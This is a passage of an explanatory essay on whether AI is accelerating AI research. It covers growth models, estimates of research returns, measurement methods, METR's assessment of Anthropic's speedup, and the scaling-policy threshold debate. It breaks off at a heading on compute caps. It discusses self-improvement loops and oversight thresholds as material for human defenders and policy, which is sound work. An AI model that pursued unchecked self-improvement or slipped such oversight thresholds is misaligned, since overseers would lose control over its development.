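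$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is labour, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula simplifies to

$$R = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}$$

With one unit of each, output is 1. Doubling the labour raises output to 1.33, and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. As labour becomes unlimited, $1/L$ goes to zero and output approaches 2, so a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would do research only twice as fast as before.

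The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. It is about 3 times the original output at an elasticity of 0.61 and about 30 times at 0.83, and there is no ceiling at 1 or above. At an elasticity of zero (the Leontief case), research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra labour adds nothing. When a ceiling applies, more AI labour eventually has almost no effect. In the growth equation, this is equivalent to $\lambda$ falling towards zero, which leaves an exponent of $1 - \beta$. Because that exponent is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

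The data hardly constrain the elasticity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it using two versions of the production function and data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimates range from Leontief to substitutes, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The same data are therefore consistent both with a bottleneck that stops acceleration and with no bottleneck. Models of how AI affects economic growth usually use values between 0.5 and 0.67, but these draw on estimates of how machines replace workers across whole economies, which may have little to do with AI research.

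Whether improvements compound depends largely on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need compute in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a much larger model. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so. The methods from Anthropic's August alignment study carried over to somewhat larger models, but the step up to a frontier model is far bigger.

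Compute won't stay constant forever. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. Those two loops could remove the ceiling, but much more slowly. Defenders planning one or two years ahead can reasonably simplify by assuming that AI won't increase compute by itself, although companies will keep buying chips.

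### What the estimates of r rest on

Most published estimates use $r$ for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is easy to confuse with the exponent. Both are above 1 when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, but their values usually differ. In the worked example, $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, a ratio of 1.9 implies an exponent of at most 1.47.

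The ratio has a simple meaning. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs such as staff. Tadepalli lists estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson alongside his own:

| Data behind the estimate | Central ratio | Range |
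|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several areas of software (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1–4 |
| Cost of running language models, with three other series (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

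Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate how progress would speed up after full automation. If the ratio stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Such forecasts depend heavily on the starting pace and the exponent. If the first doubling took 12 months and the exponent were 1.2, the same tenfold rise would take almost seven years.

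The estimates may also be too high for a world with fixed compute. They come from a period when laboratories were adding chips as well as people, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from larger experiments and training runs. Tadepalli cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI model designs with and without later innovations. The innovations they examined accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. If only those scale-independent gains continued with fixed compute, the ratio would be about 0.1. That is an extreme case, but the historical data can't show how much of the past progress would have happened without more compute, and the ratio depends heavily on the answer.

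### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

The growth equation treats research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model splits progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. People become the bottleneck if AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, because they still have to do the remaining ones. If AI takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same compute over more of the work.

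Each part has its own returns ratio, which must exceed 1. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both rates are continuous, so efficiency and research staff each more than double every year.

He gauges capability by time horizons, which the non-profit METR measures on software and research tasks. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. These numbers give a capability ratio of 3.45.

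All of the inputs are uncertain, so he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

The 49 per cent depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. Whether progress accelerates would then depend mostly on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance, and existing estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold.

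The capability ratio is probably too generous, because it assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The agents that worked on questions from unpublished papers failed through poor judgement, which no measure of task length would have predicted. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could be the most important bottleneck. The model could also err in the other direction, because it would count an AI system that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient.

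### How strong the feedback is now

Estimates of $r$ describe a future in which AI does all or most of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or compute.

In one model, AI progress accelerates when the sum of two effects exceeds 1. The first is the effect of existing methods on the search for new ones, which is usually negative because the easy ideas are gone. The second runs through AI itself, and is the effect of better methods on AI capability multiplied by the effect of higher capability on the speed of the search. All three quantities are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

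Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.6, the link from methods to capability is 0.5, and the link from capability to new methods is 0.6. The two links multiply to 0.3, which brings the total to 0.9. Because this is below the threshold of 1, any acceleration fades. If better research agents raise the last link from 0.6 to 0.9, the total becomes 1.05 and progress accelerates. A fairly small change in how useful AI is to researchers can move a laboratory across the threshold, and a new bottleneck can move it back.

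Using Epoch AI's capabilities index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with the factor of about 4 needed. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening.

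The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people may misjudge. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

This result is compatible with the higher estimates of $r$. AI could have strong returns once it does nearly all research but too little effect today, because people still do much of the work that determines the pace. A laboratory in that position would see only modest acceleration until few human tasks remained.

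Cunningham and colleagues also point out that an acceleration might be confined to narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, while broader abilities continue to improve at the old pace. That would soften the effect on the economy but help people who defend software less, because finding and exploiting a software flaw is also a coding task whose success a computer can check. Chan and colleagues give cyber abilities as an example of an area where AI could become superhuman long before it becomes superhuman in general.

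### Feedback that starts unnoticed

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proposes following one small improvement through the self-improvement loop and calculating a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. The number is the amount by which a gain in capability could raise research productivity, multiplied by the share that survives review, testing and integration into the next system, and divided by the productivity lost because the remaining problems are harder. For example, if a gain could add 3 per cent to productivity, half of that survives, and harder problems subtract 1 per cent, the number is 1.5.

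In the simplest version of the model, hiring people or buying chips makes progress faster without changing this number. Rapid progress, such as the recent acceleration at Anthropic, therefore does not by itself show that improvements are amplifying themselves. A laboratory could also cross the threshold before anyone noticed, because amplification just above it is at first slow enough to look like ordinary progress.

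The length of the development cycle limits how fast amplification can happen. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement's effect can grow by at most about half every six months, however much the laboratory spends. The cycle length is the same quantity as Ord's generation time, derived in a different way, which strengthens the case for measuring it. Amplification also ends once the problems become hard enough, unless a new approach opens up easier ones.

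In the model, improvements can compound across several laboratories even if they would fade at each one alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, and an improvement at either one also contributes 0.4 at the other, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. If both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.7 from its own improvement and 0.4 from the other's, a total of 1.1. This puts the pair above the threshold of 1, which an overseer who checked each laboratory separately would miss. The paper's simulations use illustrative values, and nobody has yet measured these numbers at a real laboratory.

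### Objections to runaway growth

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argues that letting machines design machines is a less radical change than it seems, because people already use their latest technology to build the next. For example, engineers have designed each generation of computer chips with the help of the one before, and the result was steady growth that required more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, feedback from existing technology to new technology has been well below the threshold.

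Chan and colleagues reply that people still did most of the work with the earlier tools, whereas AI is taking over a growing share of it. Each improvement then speeds up a larger part of the next round. The difference is real, but its size depends on which tasks are hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on that. If people remain essential to choosing problems and judging results, AI research will continue to resemble Naam's examples.

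A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a mathematical case against Good's intelligence explosion. In chess, increases in computing power bring diminishing returns in playing strength, and according to the post, it is very plausible that designing machines is similar. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows barely faster than linearly.

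Part of the answer is that the shape of such a curve depends on the scale. Players usually measure chess strength with Elo ratings, which are logarithms of the odds of winning, so, as Ord points out, progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds. A steady rise in Elo therefore doesn't show that the underlying progress is weak. But the objection has some support that doesn't depend on Elo, because chess is the only area in the table of estimates with a central ratio below 1. AI research may well differ from chess, though the few estimates for other areas have wide ranges.

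*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the broadest empirical objection, arguing that sixty years after Good, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement. Experiments produce modest gains over a cycle or two and then level off, and every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025 came from people. Annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

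His point about who has the ideas still largely holds for the systems that laboratories have disclosed. The rest of his evidence is weaker. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which predates his paper, kept improving for far longer than a cycle or two, though only in its code. Gains on MMLU had to shrink as models approached the top score. One of his graphs shows smooth progress with no sign of self-improvement, but he calculated its main curve from the growth of training compute and an established scaling law, so it couldn't have shown an acceleration from better algorithms even if there had been one. Rising costs support the view that ideas are getting harder to find, which every model here already includes as $\beta$. But the figures come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they can't show what happens when AI supplies the labour.

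Peter Bentley's objection is stronger on real-world testing than on hardware. Software-driven acceleration doesn't require better hardware, because the growth equation can have an exponent above 1 even with compute held constant. Testing is a much greater obstacle, because if a fault takes days to appear, each round of improvement has to last at least that long to catch it. A company could go faster by skipping the tests, but it would risk using an unreliable model to build the next one.

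Other sceptics accept that the feedback loop exists but expect some of its gains to be lost. *Lossy self-improvement*, the essay that coined the term, predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because adding agents and compute also adds friction and repeated work. $\lambda$ represents this duplication, and if it is severe enough, $r$ falls below 1 and there is no runaway growth. Defenders could still be in trouble without runaway growth. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster once, with no further compounding. A defence that takes 18 months to build would then have to withstand advances that would have taken 15 years at the human pace.

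## How to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research

An acceleration factor is the current rate of capability improvement divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. At a factor of 2, progress that used to take a laboratory a year takes six months. The factor doesn't show whether AI caused the speedup, because a laboratory can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Researchers therefore combine measurements of how fast models improve with measurements of how much AI contributes to the work. In 2026, these methods gave figures from 1.1 to 12 for a single company, Anthropic.

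### The slope of a capabilities index

To get an acceleration factor from a capabilities index, researchers plot each model's score against its date. They fit one straight line to the models before a break point and another to the models after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose 10 points a year before the break and 20 points a year after it, the factor is 2.

Fitting straight lines to capability scores assumes that the pace of progress is constant except where the line bends. To test whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven shapes for the trend, including a single line, a line with one bend, and several curves that keep getting steeper. Over a short period, a bent line and a steepening curve can fit the scores about equally well. They lead to very different forecasts, though, because the pace stays constant after a bend but keeps rising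 along a steepening curve.

A change in slope also takes time to show. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the rate doubles to 30. After three months, the index has risen by 7.5 points instead of 3.75, a difference of less than 4 points. If individual models typically score about 3 points above or below the trend, one unusually good model could produce the same difference.

With the same amount of noise and a new model every two months, a line fitted to the first six months of scores would give a new slope of between 14 and 46 points a year (a 95 per cent range), which still includes the old slope. After a full year, the range would narrow to between 23 and 37 points. That is enough to show an acceleration, but its size would still be uncertain. By then, a defender with an 18-month project would have lost most of the time in which an early warning would have helped.

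People outside the laboratory see the change later still, because they have scores only for released models. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR later got 1.9 times because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores for released models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models made that interpretation hard to defend.

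The benchmarks in a capabilities index also tend to favor problems with checkable answers, and a model can get better at solving those without improving as much at choosing what to research.

### What controlled trials found

A controlled trial compares tasks people do with AI to similar tasks they do without it. METR (2025) ran one with experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects and used the AI tools of early 2025. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

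The slowdown METR measured is out of date. METR described it as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and the coding agents of 2026 can do far more. The finding that people misjudged AI's effect on their own speed is still relevant, because many later estimates rely on people's own reports of that effect.

METR then tried to repeat the trial on a larger scale. By November 2025, around 40 developers had completed about 300 tasks in the new study, compared with 16 developers in the original (METR, 2025). But METR couldn't finish the study. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains that developers had become so dependent on AI that they refused to work without it, so METR couldn't maintain a proper control group. METR judged the data too compromised to give a reliable result. Posts online still cited the follow-up as showing an 18 per cent gain in productivity,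 which Bowley says misreads METR's article.

The refusals probably caused the trial to understate AI's effect, because the people who benefit most from AI may be the least willing to do tasks without it. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, so such trials become harder to run as their results become more important.

Even a successful trial would measure only how long one person takes to do one task. A laboratory's pace also depends on how long its training runs take, how many chips it has and which experiments it chooses to run.

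### Why staff can report 12x when the company moves at 2x

Surveys are cheap and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) says the survey had one key question about the increase in speed from AI tools and three about the increase in the value people produced.

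AI can speed up a task a lot without adding much value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. The work went 12 times faster, but if the researcher wouldn't have made the chart without AI, it may have added very little. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, and thinks the most serious flaw is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions.

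Developers can also easily give a number without making clear what it means. Anthropic had said that a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview was consistent with its experience of the model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt spells out a literal reading of that claim. AI assistance would have to be worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now, at the same quality and without burning out. The extra time would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing anything close to this.

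By October 2026 the self-reported figures were much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to rate how much the most capable internal model helped them. On average, they said it made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this was double the gain staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

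METR treated these polls as very weak evidence about the company's pace, which it put at about twice the earlier rate. But the two figures don't contradict each other, even if every answer in the poll was accurate. Suppose that research consists of steps that have to happen one after another, and that AI speeds up a share $p$ of the original working time by a factor of $s$. The whole process then speeds up by

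$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 55 per cent of the work goes 12 times faster and the rest is unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days takes 45 days for the unchanged part and about 4.6 days for the rest. The total is just under 50 days, so the whole project goes about twice as fast. The 55 per cent is a number chosen to show how the two figures can fit together, and nobody has measured it. Other values give these results for the whole process:

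| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6 times faster | 12 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20 |

If the share of research time that AI speeds up stays at 55 per cent, making that part 12 times faster instead of 6 makes the whole process only about 9 per cent faster. Raising the share to 80 per cent nearly doubles the speed of the process. Knowing which parts of research still wait for people or training runs is therefore more useful for anticipating the next acceleration than knowing how much faster the rest has become.

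The steps of real research can overlap, and people can use the time they save to test more ideas, which may lead them to a good one sooner. But extra experiments also use chips that other experiments need, and many yield nothing.

### Counting code, tasks and discoveries

Companies can count the code their staff produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't imply eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026).

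Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on the condition about quality. A coding agent can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100, or produce tools that nobody reuses. Kwa presents the assumptions and the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. His figure describes a researcher's output, so even if he's right, the company's pace could rise by less if experiments have to wait for chips.

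Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development, across all kinds of work, that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so part of any change could come from how those models rate the work.

The share of research work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds research up. If Claude did 26 per cent of a sequential project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and the index leaves out most of that assistance. It could therefore be low even if AI was speeding research up a lot, or high even if the few tasks left to people still limited the speed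 of research.

Benjamin Todd, a researcher quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the data cover only six months, and companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the remaining tasks may take much longer to automate than the first quarter of tasks did.

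Public counts of AI discoveries are even weaker evidence. A major result and a minor one each add 1 to the total. Companies decide when to publish, so results that appear in the same week may represent many months of work. People usually contribute too, and it can be hard to tell how much credit the AI deserves. Discoveries in biology or pure mathematics do little to speed up AI research, and laboratories have commercial reasons to keep quiet about discoveries that do.

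### METR's study of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that included an argument about the danger of AI automating the company's research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

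Much of the evidence was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but readers had only Anthropic's summaries.

METR's next study had far better access. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

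The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also saw internal data on how efficiently the company trained its models, counts of code changes, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and certain topics were off limits in the interviews. METR did not try out the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, had not asked to.

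Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion surprised METR. AI progress normally meets diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so the team had thought a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else.

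The main benchmark result came from the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. Since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The estimate changes considerably with the method:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
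| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The index needs that assumption to convert the number of tasks solved into a position on a scale. Going from solving 60 to 80 per cent of the tasks is a small improvement if the extra tasks are only slightly harder, and a large one if they are much harder. Different assumptions produced the spread from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A range that included these other sources of uncertainty would therefore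 be wider than the interval most headlines quoted.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which included other companies' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case including them could distort the comparison. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

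The three newest models in the analysis were unreleased Anthropic models, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most employees. That date is the relevant one for a feedback loop because the model can start contributing to research then. With these models included, a lasting change of pace looked more likely than a single jump.

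METR also noted that its overall estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress during the reference period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because gains on the AECI have sometimes understated gains in real-world effects.

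METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this assessment, which had changed several times as the team received more detailed information. Some bottlenecks also won't appear while people still lead most of the research. If AI eventually produces ideas much faster than the company can test them, compute for experiments could become scarce even though it was sufficient in October.

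thezvi takes the absence of clear bottlenecks further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The benchmark result can't support a date like that. An estimate of 1.9 since October 2025 comes from comparing one slope with another, and it doesn't reveal whether the slope will rise again. The study gives defenders a good reason to plan for further acceleration within a year, but it would be a mistake to treat that as the expected outcome on the strength of this number alone.

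### The evidence that readers cannot see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control over its methods and conclusions and could disclose where a redaction affected a finding, but it couldn't describe the missing material in any detail. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

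Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other laboratories "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

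This argument is reasonable for details such as training methods. It is less convincing for a figure such as the growth in research staff, which would help readers judge METR's explanation and probably wouldn't help a competitor much. Anthropic also had commercial interests. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month.

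METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This is more cautious than the reading by thezvi, who thinks the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence and treats the benchmark analysis as only the part of the case that METR was allowed to publish.

Even so, the study is better evidence than anything Anthropic had published on its own. An outside team with unusual access saw the public and private evidence, and its conclusion was close to what the public benchmarks suggest. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the redactions and the wide range of estimates. But the study covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

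### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and its best guess for AI's share was about 80 per cent. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

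The 80 per cent figure is a subjective judgement that METR called very uncertain. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share had grown since. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

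Compute for research is a further candidate. Training compute produces the finished model, while research compute runs the experiments that show how to train it, so ruling out the former leaves the latter open. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued on 28 November that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress depends on both:

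$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Doubling the rate of software progress takes 3.5 times as much effective labour, which includes the work of AI systems, if research compute stays fixed. It takes only twice as much if compute grows in proportion to labour, so AI needs to contribute much less to produce the same acceleration.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 per cent once one accounts for the extra compute. The equation shows roughly why. When labour and compute grow together, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the growth in logarithmic terms, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent. He says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation, but it does depend on how much Anthropic expanded its research compute.

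It is also unclear what should count as AI's share. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, the chips and the AI caused the acceleration together, and most of it would not have happened without AI. Tadepalli's calculation is more useful for showing how much the speedup depends on buying chips. A company that stopped buying them for experiments would lose some of the speedup even if its models kept improving, and he sees this as an argument for regulating research compute. The feedback is also weaker than METR's 80 per cent suggests, because chips that a company has to buy don't come from the loop.

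For now, AI contributes mostly as an assistant. By McCandlish's account of the study, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If that happens, the 80 per cent figure would quickly go out of date, along with every estimate that depends on how people and AI currently divide the work.

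### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards once AI research passes a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". People disagree about whether the company has crossed that threshold, and much of the disagreement is about the number 2.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the factor at less than 2. METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible there that the overall factor had exceeded 2. Using these private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested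 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had 10 business days to test the model on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public AI research competition, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. The model's system card included a summary of this work, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it.

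That evaluation can't settle the dispute. METR described it as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. thezvi reports that the system card gave the speedup as 1.5 times or more, so the true figure could be above or below 2.

In November METR published a separate assessment of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. This was her own interpretation, and the study did not say that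 the threshold had been crossed.

McCandlish replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its pace, its position under the policy and new steps on safety and security.

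A threshold at a factor of 2 is very hard to apply to the evidence so far, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of it. The result also depends on whether the threshold refers to the company's overall pace of progress or only the part due to AI, so people who agree about all the measurements can still disagree about whether it has been reached. If the overall pace counts, METR's judgement of about 2 puts Anthropic at the threshold. If only the part due to AI counts, a doubled pace with 80 per cent of the increase from AI gives a factor of 1.8. With Tadepalli's share of less than half, the factor is below 1.5.

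An early warning threshold can reasonably take effect while the evidence is still ambiguous, because waiting for a clear result would use up the time the warning is meant to provide. METR's judgement on the models of 15 July became public 16 weeks later, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

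## Ways to limit the speed of self-improvement

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the AI research threshold in its safety policy. As Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this judgment on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

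A threshold limits speed only if something slows down when a company reaches it. A company or a government could slow self-improvement by limiting research agents' computing power, the size of the step from one model to the next, or the work AI may do without a person's approval, or by blocking the training or use of a model altogether.

### Capping the compute for research

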